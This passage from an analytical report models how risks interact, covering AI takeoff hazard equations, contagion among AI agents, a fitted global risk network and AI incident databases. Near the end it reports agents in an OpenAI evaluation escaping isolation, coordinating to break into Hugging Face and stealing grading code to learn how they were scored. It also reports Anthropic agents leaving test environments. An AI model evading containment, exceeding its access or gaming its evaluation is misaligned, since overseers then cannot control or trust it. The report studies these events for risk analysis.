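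Gan takes the starting figure of 75 percent from the AI Futures Project's worked example, along with the judgement he uses to derive the productivity of safety research. When he starts from 25 percent instead, the same kind of policy lowers the probability to 14 percent. In terms of cumulative hazard, the policy removes about 49 percent in both cases. The model determines this percentage, but the level of risk before and after the policy depends on the user's initial estimate.

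Even the percentage depends on how productive safety research is. In his paper on risk ceilings, Gan writes that nobody has measured that productivity in units of hazard, and he calls the scenario's magnitudes "judgments, not estimates".

### Whether faster progress can be safer

Gan credits his accounting of the two hazards to the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose conclusion seems opposed to his. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) argues that speeding up technological development across the board tends to lower the chance that a catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run. Faster growth shortens the time society spends at each dangerous level of technology. It also makes people richer sooner, and richer people are willing to give up more consumption for safety. The paper allows exceptions for extreme policy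 failures and for cases where acceleration itself adds enough danger. A later version (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) adds that once any risky technology exists, the growth rate that minimises risk is typically positive and may be high.

Much of the disagreement comes from what each model allows to vary. Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as one quantity that can grow faster or slower. Gan lets safety research continue while capability research slows, so delay increases protection as well as exposure. When Gan sets the productivity of safety research to zero, his model agrees with theirs. A rule that stretches the takeoff from 18 to 30 months then raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the extra year adds state hazard without adding any safety knowledge. In one comparison in the paper on computing power, slowing capability research stops reducing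 the hazard once safety research is less than about a sixth as productive as Gan assumes.

The argument matters for trigger events because many of them change the speed of AI development. A war that accelerated AI would shorten exposure to state hazard, but it would also leave less time for safety research. Whether the war made loss of control more likely would depend on how productive that research is, which nobody has measured.

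### Adding an incident to Gan's equation

The hazard in Gan's equation depends only on capability, the speed of progress and safety knowledge, so a failed takeover attempt in month 10 would not change the hazard in month 11. The same equation appears in all four papers, so none has a trigger event in the sense of the two-state model.

Adding one would be easy, because an incident could act through any of the three quantities. Suppose an AI-assisted attack led companies to abandon safety research for six months while capability research continued at full speed. They would lose 0.52 units of safety knowledge, which would raise every later hazard by 68 percent. The second and third rows below show the results of running Gan's baseline with this change.

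| Event during the takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Safety research stops for months 0 to 6 | 90% |
| Safety research stops for months 12 to 18 | 86% |
| A 12-month pause in capability research at the start | 40% |

The early interruption is worse, although almost all the danger comes late, because the lost knowledge is never recovered and every later model is less well protected. In the earlier example with a doubling hazard, an attack raised the hazard for only five years, and one in year 20 added eight times as much hazard as one in year 5. An analyst therefore needs to know whether an incident's damage is temporary or permanent before concluding when incidents are most dangerous.

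The last row shows an incident that frightens governments into a pause. Gan took the 40 percent from the AI Futures Project's judgement of what strict safety assessments would achieve, rather than deriving it. He applied it to a 12-month pause in which safety research continues and computing power stays constant, and set the productivity of safety research to produce that figure. With the same equation and starting point, an incident can therefore raise the risk to 90 percent or lower it to 40 percent, depending on how governments and companies respond.

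Two of Gan's papers include other kinds of interaction. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where a catastrophe at any one ruins all three. The chance of catastrophe is 75 percent if the companies race and 5.8 percent under a common limit on research that would stretch the takeoff to 69 months. If only one company slowed to that limit, its rivals would slow somewhat too, and the risk would fall to 57 percent. Competition is a common cause that raises the hazard at every company at once, but an accident at one company does not change the hazard at the others.

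Gan's paper on agreements between countries comes closest to modeling a trigger event. Two countries agree to pause AI development, and either may secretly break the agreement. Gan assumes a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if both comply, 20 percent if one advances without a response, and 40 percent if the other finds out in time and the race resumes. With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a country that cheated anyway would have about a 32 percent chance of being caught in time. A breach would therefore raise the average probability of catastrophe from 10 to about 26 percent. The risk of discovery deters breaches, but a breach that is discovered in time is twice as likely to lead to catastrophe as one that draws no response. Gan chose all of these probabilities for illustration, and they apply to a single round of decisions, so they do not show how long the danger would last.

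The same paper also has a much stronger link that reduces risk. In the main version, the first country to complete the takeoff ends the hazard for both, for example by intervening to stop dangerous development elsewhere. In this report's terms, completing the takeoff multiplies the other country's hazard by zero. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* mentions that a superintelligence that did not cause a catastrophe could similarly prevent all later ones.

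Gan also runs the model without assuming that the first country's success ends the danger for both, so each country's hazard continues until its own takeoff is complete. After a joint 24-month pause with safety research, the probability of catastrophe is 7 percent with the assumption and 79 percent without it. The low figure therefore depends on the assumption, which Gan says plainly is not a result.

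### Shared faults and contagion among AI agents

Sriram Nagaraj and Seung Jung Lee, banking economists in the US Federal Reserve system, do include events that cause further events. Their paper *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) models a fleet of AI agents that all run on the same underlying model and can affect one another. A fault in the shared model is a common shock that hits the whole fleet at once. A compromised agent can also pass harm to its neighbours, and they represent this spread with a self-exciting process.

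Contagion and shared faults respond to different remedies. In a simple example with invented numbers, 1,000 agents each fail on their own at a rate of 0.01 a year, which gives about ten failures a year. If each failure directly triggers 0.5 further failures on average, the total rises to about 20. The agents also share a model, and a fault in it that would disable all of them has a hazard of 0.01 a year. The chance that at least half the fleet fails in a given year is then about 1 percent, nearly all of it from the shared fault. Stopping contagion completely or enlarging the fleet to a million agents would leave that chance at about 1 percent.

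Nagaraj and Lee call this remainder a systemic floor and conclude that the fleet's owners can lower it only by preventing the fault or ending the shared dependence. If they ended the dependence by splitting the 1,000 agents equally between two unrelated models with the same fault rate, the chance of losing the whole fleet to such faults in one year would fall from 1 percent to 0.01 percent, but the chance of losing at least half of it would rise to about 2 percent. Using two models is therefore clearly better if only total failure is irreversible, but worse if losing half the fleet is irreversible too.

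They also consider agents that take cues from one another. If agents defer more to their peers under stress, the whole fleet can go wrong together even without a fault in the shared model. This resembles an elevated state because a disturbance makes each agent more sensitive to the others' mistakes.

Nagaraj and Lee study guardrails that monitor agents while they run. They prove that, for an irreversible event, the probability of eventually leaving the safe state is the same under every such guardrail policy and depends only on the event's hazard rate. The proof relies on an explicit assumption they call commit-exogeneity. The result would not hold in the two-state model, where a guardrail that caught survivable attacks would keep the world out of the elevated state. In the 30-year example, that lowers the total risk from 18.5 to 8.6 percent. Applying the theorem to AI catastrophe therefore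 requires first deciding whether survivable incidents can change the irreversible hazard, which is the question in dispute.

Nagaraj and Lee describe their work as preliminary and their numerical parameters as illustrative. They regard fitting the model to data from real deployments as the central problem they leave open.

### What calculation can settle

Analysts can learn a lot from models like these without believing their inputs. The forum post's AI trend implies almost no danger for fifty years, and a reader can accept or reject that implication without new data. Gan's two rules for when the hazard ends produce results 72 percentage points apart, so an argument about long pauses should address that choice of rule before the finer details of computing budgets. Some conclusions also hold across a wide range of inputs. In Gan's model, early safety research works better than late research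 at the same cost, whether the starting risk is 75 or 25 percent.

Agreement between such models is weaker evidence when they share inputs. Gan's four papers use the same hazard equation and take their main inputs from one worked example by the AI Futures Project. If that example overstates how much a year of safety research achieves, all four are wrong in the same direction. The forum post starts from Ord's total, so it adds no support for that total.

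None of these models can show how large a real interaction is. In the two-state example, an analyst who thinks that attacks multiply the takeover hazard by seven gets a total of 18.5 percent, while one who thinks that attacks cut it to a quarter gets 7.2 percent, and both calculations are correct. Running the model ten thousand times with multipliers drawn from a range would give a distribution of totals, but its centre and width would come from the range the analyst chose. Estimating the multiplier requires observing what happened after earlier events. One attempt to do this, for a network model of global risks, used thirteen years of records.

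## A model fitted to thirteen years of global risk events

In *Failure dynamics of the global risk network*, Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2015) used records of fifty global risks from 2000 to 2012 to estimate how much one active risk raises the hazard of others. The risks include banking crises, food shortages and terrorism, but none concerns AI. The estimated hazard multiplier is above one and comes from recorded events rather than a modeller's choice. Its size is very uncertain and depends on many decisions about what counted as an event.

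### Fifty risks, 515 links and 156 months

The risks come from the World Economic Forum's 2013 *Global Risks Report*, which lists ten in each of five groups: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal and technological. More than 1,000 experts from government, industry and universities rated how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5. Szymanski and colleagues used the average score for each risk.

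Each expert also named up to ten pairs of risks that they thought influenced each other. The researchers treated two risks as linked if at least one expert named the pair. This gave 515 links, or 42 percent of all possible pairs, so the average risk was linked to about 21 others.

To build the historical record, the researchers searched news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia, and judged whether each risk was active in each of 156 months, which gave 7,800 entries. Szymanski, Lin and colleagues (2013) described the procedure in an earlier version of the paper. They first marked each risk as active or inactive for each year, making 650 judgements, and then chose the months in which each active period began and ended, with a possible error of one to six months.

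### Three processes and three parameters

Szymanski and colleagues compare their model to house fires in a city. A dormant risk can start on its own (internal onset), like a fire from a faulty appliance, or an active neighbour can set it off (caused onset), like a fire that spreads from next door. An active risk ends (recovery) at a rate that does not depend on its neighbours.

Thirteen years of data could not support a separate rate for every risk and every link. The researchers let the expert scores determine how the risks compare with one another, and fitted only three parameters to set the overall rates. They rescaled each average score to a number s between 0 and 1, so that a score of 3 becomes 0.5. Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2017), in *Evolution of the Global Risk Network Mean-Field Stability Point*, a follow-up by the same group, give the probabilities for one month:

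- Internal onset: 1 − (1 − s)^α
- Onset caused by one particular active neighbour: 1 − (1 − s)^β
- Recovery: (1 − s)^γ

For a dormant risk with n active neighbours, the chances of internal and caused onset combine as in the independence benchmark, so the probability of onset in a month is

1 − (1 − s)^(α + βn).

The matching hazard is −ln(1 − s) × (α + βn), which means that every active neighbour adds the same amount. The values that make the recorded history most probable are α = 0.365, β = 0.14 and γ = 427 with time measured in decades, or about 0.0030, 0.0012 and 3.56 with time measured in months. Here is what they imply for two risks:

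| | Average score of 3 (s = 0.5) | Average score of 4.2 (s = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly chance of onset, no active neighbours | 0.21% | 0.49% |
| Monthly chance of onset, seven active neighbours | 0.77% | 1.8% |
| Monthly chance of recovery | 8.5% | 0.33% |
| Average length of an active spell | 1 year | 26 years |

Each active neighbour raises a risk's hazard of onset by 38 percent of its internal hazard (0.14/0.365). One active neighbour therefore multiplies the hazard of onset by 1.38, and seven multiply it by 3.7.

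The model cannot represent an active risk that makes others less likely to start, because β cannot be negative, but if protective effects had outweighed harmful ones, the best-fitting value of β would have been zero. In versions where neighbours could speed up recovery, the best-fitting strength of that effect was zero.

A single expert score determines how often a risk starts on its own, how easily its neighbours set it off and how long it lasts. This largely explains the paper's ranking of risks by *contagion potential*, the average number of other risks that a risk sets off when it is the only one active. Severe income disparity ranks first, followed by chronic fiscal imbalances, rising greenhouse gas emissions and water supply crises. Ranking the risks by raw likelihood score gives the same top four. Income disparity leads mainly because experts gave it the highest score, which in this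 model makes it last for decades. The fit does not measure whether inequality sets off more crises per year than other risks, because the model uses the same β for all 515 links.

Cyber attacks are the item on the list closest to an AI-assisted attack on a power grid. In the model, they start often but have low contagion potential. That result also depends on which links the experts named and how they scored the risk. It is not a record of what followed past cyber attacks.

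### What the links add

The researchers tested whether links matter by setting β to zero and refitting the other parameters. They compared the two models by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to the recorded history. Values closer to zero indicate a better fit.

| Model | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|
| Expert scores and links | −415.6 |
| Expert scores, no links | −420.1 |
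| Expert scores read directly as ten-year probabilities, no links | −420.2 |
| The same rates for every risk and every pair, no expert data | −437.1 |

The log-likelihood difference of 4.5 between the first two models means the recorded history is about 90 times as probable with links as without them. The model with links has one more parameter, but a likelihood-ratio test that allows for this still favours it at the 0.01 significance level. If links had no effect, an improvement this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The expert scores matter more than the links, since even without links the model that uses the scores fits better than the uniform one by 17 units.

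The evidence for links was weaker in the 2013 version, where the log-likelihoods were −501.7 with links and −503.8 without, a likelihood ratio of about eight to one. The result was significant only at the 0.05 level. When Szymanski and colleagues randomly shifted the starting and ending months in five trials, the advantage of the model with links remained significant at that level in four. The formula for the model without links is the same in both versions, but its log-likelihood changed by more than 80 units, which suggests that the researchers revised the event record between versions.

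*Evolution of Threats in the Global Risk Network* (Niu, Moussawi and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of alternative models tried at 60. Choosing the best of many models on one set of data makes that model look more significant than it is. The problem is less serious here than it might be, because a model with no links is an obvious comparison to make.

The 2015 model fits no better when it takes account of how many experts named each link. This casts some doubt on whether the links show which risks cause which. If the experts knew, a link that many of them named should be stronger than one that a single expert named. The links may therefore improve the fit for a cruder reason, such as a tendency for risks to start when many others are already active. Fitting the model with the same number of randomly placed links would help distinguish these explanations.

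In long simulations, an average of 13.8 risks are active with links and 10.75 without them. This difference does not isolate the effect of the links, because the researchers refitted the model without links to the same recorded onsets. That model treats every onset as internal, so its α rose from 0.365 to 0.91 to make up for the missing links.

The links have a larger effect within the fitted model. Removing them while keeping α at 0.365 would make every onset rate 60 percent lower than in the model without links. Based on the average and spread the paper gives for the number of active risks in that model, only about five or six risks would remain active. By this calculation, the links account for about eight of the 13.8 active risks rather than three. Whether their real-world effect is close to this depends on whether the fit correctly separated internal from caused onset.

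### What the experts' scores contain

Reading the scores directly as probabilities works almost as well as fitting them. With α fixed at 1 and no links, a risk's chance of starting within ten years equals its rescaled score, so an average score of 3 means 50 percent and 4 means 75 percent. This lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.02 percent. Szymanski and colleagues conclude that the experts' forecasts of total onset are nearly perfect.

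A value of α close to 1 is weak evidence that the experts can forecast well. The World Economic Forum published their scores in 2013, after the thirteen years in the record, so the experts already knew about the financial crisis and the wars when they scored the risks. A value close to 1 also means only that the scores are about right on average, so some could be far too high and others far too low.

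The experts' scores seem to describe the total chance of onset, whether a risk starts on its own or another risk triggers it. When the model includes links between risks, α falls to 0.365 because the links account for much of the chance the experts scored. A modeller who treated the scores as internal risk alone and then added links would count many onsets twice, and this mistake is just as easy to make with AI forecasts.

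The drop in α also gives a rough estimate of how much of the recorded onset was caused by neighbouring risks. If the total hazard is the same in both models, the internal share is 0.365/0.91, or 40 percent, and the neighbours' share is 60 percent. Niu and colleagues' 2017 paper gives a higher figure for neighbours, about three quarters, but for the model's long-run state, not the thirteen years.

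An expert's total is correct only for the conditions the expert has in mind. In the fitted model, a risk with a score of 3 has a 22 percent chance of starting within ten years if none of its neighbours is active, and a 61 percent chance if seven of them are active throughout. The expert's 50 percent lies between these figures but doesn't show how much the chance depends on the number of active neighbours.

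### Fires in an artificial city

The data record each onset but not whether it was internal or caused by another risk, so the fit has to infer this from timing and from differences between risks. If risks start more often when more of their neighbours are active, the fitted β is higher. *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model* (Lin, Moussawi and colleagues, 2017) tested how well this works by simulating fires in an artificial city using known parameters.

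The city had 56 houses of three sizes. Small houses stood close together and caught fire more easily, while large ones stood further apart. After a fire, a house could not burn again until it had been rebuilt. Lin and colleagues simulated 50 histories at each of seven lengths, from 100 to 6,400 time steps. They then tried to recover the parameters from a record that showed when each house burned but not how any fire had started.

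The average estimate was close to the true value, and the typical error roughly halved when the record was four times as long. With 6,400 steps, the standard deviation was about 7 percent of the true value for internal fires and 3 percent for fires that spread. By the same rule, a record of 156 steps, the length of the global risk data, would give errors of about 42 and 20 percent. Global risks start less often than these fires, so their record contains less information per step.

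The errors in the two parameters also offset each other. If the estimate of α is too high, a β that is too low can produce nearly the same number of fires. Lin and colleagues raised α by one standard deviation and lowered β by one standard deviation, then did the reverse. The predicted number of fires and the predicted time that houses spent in each state changed by less than 2 percent.

Two parameter sets can give almost the same forecast of how many houses will burn next year but very different estimates of how much preventing one fire would protect the neighbours. An insurer who needs only the forecast can use either set, but someone deciding whether to prevent a fire for the neighbours' sake needs to know which set is closer to the truth. The same problem applies to trigger events. If most onsets are internal, ending one crisis early does little to reduce the other hazards.

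In the global risk model, the likelihood ratio puts β about three standard errors above zero. As β rises, α has to fall to keep the total onset unchanged. By a rough calculation, the multiplier for one active neighbour ranges from about 1.2 to 2.0 within one standard error of β. Within two, it ranges from barely above one to a value so high that almost no onset would be internal.

Published error bounds do not cover this. Niu and colleagues' 2018 paper gives an 18 percent bound for onset in the 2013 network, but it applies to a weighted combination of α and β, and they calculated it after discarding the worst third of their simulated fits. Szymanski and colleagues report that their parameters change by at most 1.4 percent when they add noise to the expert scores, but they do not vary the short event record in that test.

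### What counted as an active risk

All these calculations assume that the record is right. The 2018 paper, which extends the record, lists many of the rules for deciding when a risk is active. High unemployment counts as active in the United States when the rate is above 7.5 percent. Severe income disparity counts as active when the richest 1 percent of Americans receive more than 20 percent of all income, and pervasive corruption does when at least one country scores below 10 percent on an international index. When a statistic comes out once a year, its value is used for all twelve months. Other researchers could reasonably choose different thresholds and get different dates for when each risk was active.

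Slow trends are another problem. According to Niu and colleagues' 2017 paper, most risks in the 2013 network are continually active or continually dormant. If a risk is active throughout the record, its neighbours can't be compared before and after it began. The 7,800 entries therefore contain far less information than 7,800 independent observations would, because most only repeat the month before.

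These long-lasting risks can also produce strangely long cascades. In one set of simulations, Szymanski and colleagues switched off internal onset and started with a single active risk, so only neighbouring risks could trigger later onsets. When the first risk was a water supply crisis, the cascade had more than a 1 percent chance of lasting beyond 10,000 months, or more than eight centuries. Links run both ways in the model, so chronic risks can keep triggering each other. Szymanski and colleagues suggest using different dynamics for chronic and sporadic risks, and letting the parameters change slowly over time.

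Some risks overlap by definition. Niu and colleagues note that "failure of global governance" is close in scope to "interstate conflict", because both include the inability to resolve wars. One war can therefore activate two linked risks without either causing the other. A common cause, such as a recession that starts several economic risks within a few months, could also raise β.

Some of the record does fit a causal reading. In Niu and colleagues' account, the bursting of the American housing bubble led to the subprime mortgage crisis, which led to high unemployment and the European debt crisis. Few economists would treat these events as unrelated. But a single β averages such cases with hundreds of links that have much less evidence behind them. Because every link is symmetric, the model also assumes that unemployment raises the risk of a mortgage crisis as strongly as a mortgage crisis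 raises the risk of unemployment.

### Later networks and AI

The World Economic Forum revises its list every year, so the group has had to refit the model. For the 2017 list, Niu and colleagues relabelled the old events and extended the record to August 2017.

| | 2013 network | 2017 network |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | 50 | 30 |
| Links | 515 | 275 |
| Share of possible pairs linked | 42% | 63% |
| α (monthly) | 0.0030 | 0.0053 |
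| β (monthly) | 0.0012 | 0.0030 |
| Hazard multiplier for one active neighbour | 1.38 | 1.57 |

The multiplier is above one in both networks, which is mildly reassuring, but the two fits are not independent because they share most of their history. β more than doubled between the two. Niu and colleagues note that many risks in the newer network are active only intermittently. Merging and redefining risks can therefore change the parameters even if the world has not changed.

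The 2018 paper does the same for each year from 2013 to 2017. It also gives another argument for the links. The most extreme month in the original record lies 1.82 standard deviations from the average of simulations with links, and 2.67 from the average of simulations without them. This favours the model with links, but the comparison uses the same thirteen years of data to which the model was fitted.

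Brissette, Niu and colleagues (2021), in *Heuristic assessment of choices for risk network control*, applied the model to the 2020 list. They held infectious disease permanently active to represent COVID-19, and asked which seven other risks a government should act on to reduce risk activity across the network at the lowest cost. The seven they chose to resemble actual policy, including unemployment and failure of national governance, did worse than an average random set. They warn that this set may not match what governments did, and for simplicity they gave every risk the same cost. They also say experts need to keep re-evaluating the links and their weights.

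All of these papers come from one group at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, and none tests the model's forecasts against events after the fit. As an informal check, long simulations of the 2013 network can be compared with later events. Chronic fiscal imbalances are active 68 percent of the time in the simulations, but most economic risks in the extended record became inactive after 2014. Niu and colleagues attribute this to economic recovery and refit the model to a new network. Their explanation is reasonable because the simulations assume a fixed network, but explaining wrong forecasts this way means they do not count as evidence against the model.

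The model is even less informative about AI catastrophe. Every risk in it can become inactive again, so it has no absorbing state, and it estimates the number of active risks rather than the probability of irreversible catastrophe. The 2013 list contains no risk from advanced AI. The closest entries are the unforeseen consequences of nanotechnology, which has links to only two other risks, and of new life science technologies. The group dropped both from later networks, along with several others, mostly because they had not yet occurred.

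The model's multiplier of 1.38 is an average over links such as the one between food shortages and migration, and there is no reason to expect the link between an AI-assisted attack and AI takeover to have the same strength, or even the same sign. If an analyst used it anyway in the 30-year example without recovery, replacing the assumed multiplier of seven, the total risk would fall from 18.5 to 9.3 percent, only slightly above the 8.8 percent sum of the separate routes.

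## What records of incidents can show about one failure causing another

The multiplier of 1.38 for global risks relies on timing to reveal causes, but a common cause can produce the same clusters of events.

### Clusters without causation

Suppose half of all possible worlds average 0.02 serious AI incidents a year, because their AI companies are careful. The other half average 0.10 a year, because a commercial race has made the companies careless. The rate in each world never changes, and no incident causes another.

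The chance of at least one incident in the first ten years is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18.1 percent, in a careful world and 1 − exp(−1), or 63.2 percent, in a careless one. An early incident is therefore a sign of a careless world. Of the worlds that have one, 77.7 percent are careless, so their average rate in later years is

0.777 × 0.10 + 0.223 × 0.02 = 0.082 a year.

Among worlds with no incident in the first decade, only 31.0 percent are careless, and the average later rate is 0.045 incidents a year. Worlds with an early incident therefore have about 1.8 times as many later incidents as the others. Preventing the early incidents would not prevent any later ones, but an analyst who mistook 1.8 for a hazard multiplier would expect it to cut later incidents in those worlds by 45 percent.

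In this example, the estimated rate of incidents also jumps and decays as it would in a self-exciting process. An observer who does not know which kind of world they live in, and has seen ten years without an incident, should expect 0.045 incidents a year. If an incident then happens, their estimate should rise to 0.075, and after ten more quiet years it should fall to 0.060. The estimate changes only because the observer has new information, while the actual rate stays the same.

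If a common cause stays constant, a long enough record from a single world would show whether incidents trigger one another, because incidents at a constant rate do not cluster. But real common causes change over time. If a race starts, stops and starts again, incidents will cluster while it is on. A self-exciting model could therefore fit better than a constant-rate model whether incidents trigger one another or share a changing cause. A fair test has to compare it with a model whose rate varies over time for other reasons.

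### What cyberattack data show

Several studies have fitted Hawkes processes to cyberattacks, which are far more numerous than serious AI incidents. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) cites one that found contagion in attacks on key internet services. Another found that Hawkes models described data breaches recorded by the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse more realistically than Poisson models, in which events do not affect one another. *Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (2023) notes that the breach study covered several types of attack in several sectors, so it included effects of one type on another.

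Callegaro and colleagues also give two examples of why attacks come in bursts. Malware spreads from one computer to the next, so one infection causes another. When a software flaw is discovered, many attackers can exploit it at once, so their attacks have a common cause. The 2023 model partly separates these effects by letting both earlier attacks and newly published flaws raise the attack rate, but any common cause it leaves out can still look like contagion.

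In *Predicting Tail-Risk Escalation in IDS Alert Time Series*, Gurjar and Camp (2026) compared a Hawkes process with a constant rate and with a rate that varied over time independently of earlier alerts. They used 251 million intrusion-detection alerts from the network of a US public university. The Hawkes process fitted best on a random 1 percent sample. On the full data, however, the estimated excitation shrank substantially, and the alerts looked more like a process with a smoothly changing rate.

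In a separate test, they grouped the alerts into windows of one to 15 minutes. Excitation was strongest in windows of one to two minutes and fell quickly as the windows got longer.

The sample showed more triggering than the full data, which is puzzling because random sampling usually drops either an alert or the one that set it off, and this should hide triggering. The sample is therefore weak evidence for cascades. Excitation within a minute or two may also come from a single network scan, which can produce many alerts. Over longer periods, clustering may reflect daily rhythms, since the alerts in this study became less frequent at night.

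Alerts are not successful attacks, so these results don't rule out contagion between attacks. But 251 million records did not produce a stable estimate of self-excitation, so a few hundred AI incidents seem unlikely to produce one.

### How many events a test needs

*A new method for augmenting short time series* (Utkarsh, Shah and colleagues, 2026) uses simulations to study how much data it takes to tell a Hawkes process from a constant rate. With short series, the test often selected the constant rate even though events were triggering one another. The length needed depended on how strong the triggering was and how long it lasted, so the paper gives no general threshold.

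One trial used ten simulated series of each kind, with 30 events in each series. The self-exciting series had a branching ratio of 0.57, so over a long run more than half of the events would be triggered by earlier ones. Even so, single series were often inconclusive. Pooling the ten series of each kind, for 300 events per kind, gave the right answer for both.

They then applied the method to 39 people with sickle cell disease who recorded their pain in a phone app. Analysed separately, 28 of the 39 records favoured a constant rate. After they pooled patients with similar records, 36 favoured self-excitation.

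The pooled result should be interpreted cautiously because the fitted effect of one pain event on the next lasted only between 30 seconds and six minutes, while the app asked for a report every day. Some patients may have made several entries in one sitting, in which case the effect reflects how they entered data rather than pain causing more pain. AI incident records have a similar problem when several news stories describe one event.

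Pooling can also create false excitation. If we combined the careful and careless worlds from the earlier example and fitted one background rate to both, the incidents in the careless worlds would look as if they had triggered one another. Utkarsh and colleagues pool only series with similar gaps between events, and warn that pooling can mislead when the series come from different processes. They compare excitation only with a constant rate, so 300 events may be too few to rule out a drifting rate.

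### What AI incident databases record

Most public records of AI incidents come from news reports. The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, which the non-governmental Responsible AI Collaborative maintains. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) gives a total of 1,366 distinct incidents in the database as of March 2026, drawn from 5,499 reports. The database gained fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford figures that the website Globaia cites.

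The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger monitor that had listed about 17,000 incidents and hazards by September 2026. In this field, a "hazard" is an event that could plausibly lead to harm, not a rate. The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to get more attention.

These totals depend heavily on how an incident is defined. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pooled records from three databases, including both of these, and counted 1,901 incidents. It excluded events that caused no harm and treated each continuous episode as one incident, along with any investigations, lawsuits or recalls that followed. To find duplicates, it grouped records with similar wording and dates within 45 days of each other, then used a language model to identify which ones described the same incident.

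Those rules are sensible for counting harms, but they also affect any test of whether one incident caused another. Counting duplicates separately creates false clusters, but merging records too freely deletes real clusters, because an incident that sets off a similar one a week later looks much like a duplicate. *Whose Risks Count?* limits the risk of deleting real clusters by never merging two records that human editors had kept apart.

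Editors' choices also create clusters in incident records. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, describes the 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. About 15 concern manipulated media in Kosovo. Atherton had noticed reports about an election there and then searched back through local coverage. He warns against treating such concentrations as measures of how often harm occurs.

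The same batch has five consecutive entries connected with one war in Iran. In one, an AI targeting system was reportedly implicated in a deadly strike on a primary school. In another, two chatbots reportedly misidentified a genuine photograph of graves from a school strike. The chatbots could not have made that error if there had been no strike to photograph. The other three entries are a doctored satellite image, a chatbot's mistake about a video of Israel's prime minister and a fake video about the war's origins. They seem to share only the war as a common cause. This difference is clear from the descriptions but would be lost in a model that used only dates and categories.

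### Comparing the database with mandatory reports

Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, tested how well the AI Incident Database tracks actual events. They studied self-driving vehicles because companies that test them in California must report every collision within ten days and also report the miles they drive. They sorted each month into one of six phases, such as "rapid expansion", once using the database and once using the official reports.

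The two versions agreed in 15.3 percent of the 85 months, compared with 9.7 percent expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is zero for chance agreement and one for perfect agreement, was 0.062. The monthly counts were only weakly correlated (0.12), and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for delay did not produce a significant correlation.

The two versions disagree partly because the database had no incidents in 46 of the months, while the official reports gave every month a phase with collisions, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the two versions agreed about a third of the time, compared with roughly a fifth expected by chance. This agreement is better than the headline figure suggests, but still far too weak to show whether one incident changed the rate of others.

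Media attention can even make an effect appear to be the opposite of what it is. The robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Its reported collisions then fell to near zero, but incidents in the database rose over the next six months because press coverage had surged. A researcher who used only the database could conclude that the suspension had made driving more dangerous.

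Abraham and colleagues looked at 17 such events, including fatal crashes, new rules and company decisions. They expected nine to be followed by more incidents and eight by fewer. Incidents changed as expected after six events, changed in the opposite direction after eight and showed no clear change after three. None of the changes was statistically significant. Abraham and colleagues suggest that companies often reacted too fast for a before-and-after comparison to separate the effects of an event from the effects of the response. Uber, for example, stopped testing within nine days of one of its cars killing a pedestrian in 2018, so the six months after the crash reflect both the crash and the halt in testing.

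Reporting delays also differ between types of incident. They averaged 170 days for vehicle incidents, while the median for deepfakes after 2021 was one day. If a vehicle incident provoked a wave of deepfakes, the deepfakes could enter the record first, and an analyst who relied on report dates would get the direction of causation wrong.

Rising use is another common cause, because it raises the number of incidents of every type at once. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates that US users had about 4 million conversations with chatbots about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot responded badly rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, but the share fell from 60 to 33 percent. These rough figures extend OpenAI's data to other companies, but they still show how total harm can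 grow while each use becomes safer.

No published study appears to have estimated how one broad type of real-world AI incident, such as misuse, affects the rate of another, such as loss of control. Abraham and colleagues considered Hawkes processes for incidents involving vehicles and deepfakes but judged the data too sparse. The nearest attempt is *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* by Yan, Roze and colleagues (2026). In an exploratory test with 52 incidents, they found that past errors of two types helped to predict later errors within coding agents' sessions, but the test does not establish causation.

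### The Hugging Face break-in as a single case

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 had joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

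OpenAI itself was also harmed. In an account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), the company says that on July 19 five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on its research computers and retrieve private grading code. This is stronger evidence of causation than incidents happening close together, because investigators could trace how some agents used what others had done. But a database that counts a continuous episode as one incident might record all of this as a single event, without showing that one failure led to another.

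The official responses came more slowly. California sued OpenAI on November 16, calling the attack a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). In early December, according to Reuters (2026), Bloomberg reported that the European Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had also left test environments and hacked other systems.

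In the two-state model, the break-in was survivable and is a candidate trigger event. Coding it as an actual trigger would require knowing that it changed another hazard. Lawsuits and investigations might lower the hazard of losing control by making companies contain their agents better. Publicity might raise the hazard of misuse by showing attackers what groups of agents can do. Anthropic's incidents do not establish whether the break-in changed another hazard, since similar models and testing methods could have caused trouble at both companies without either affecting the other.

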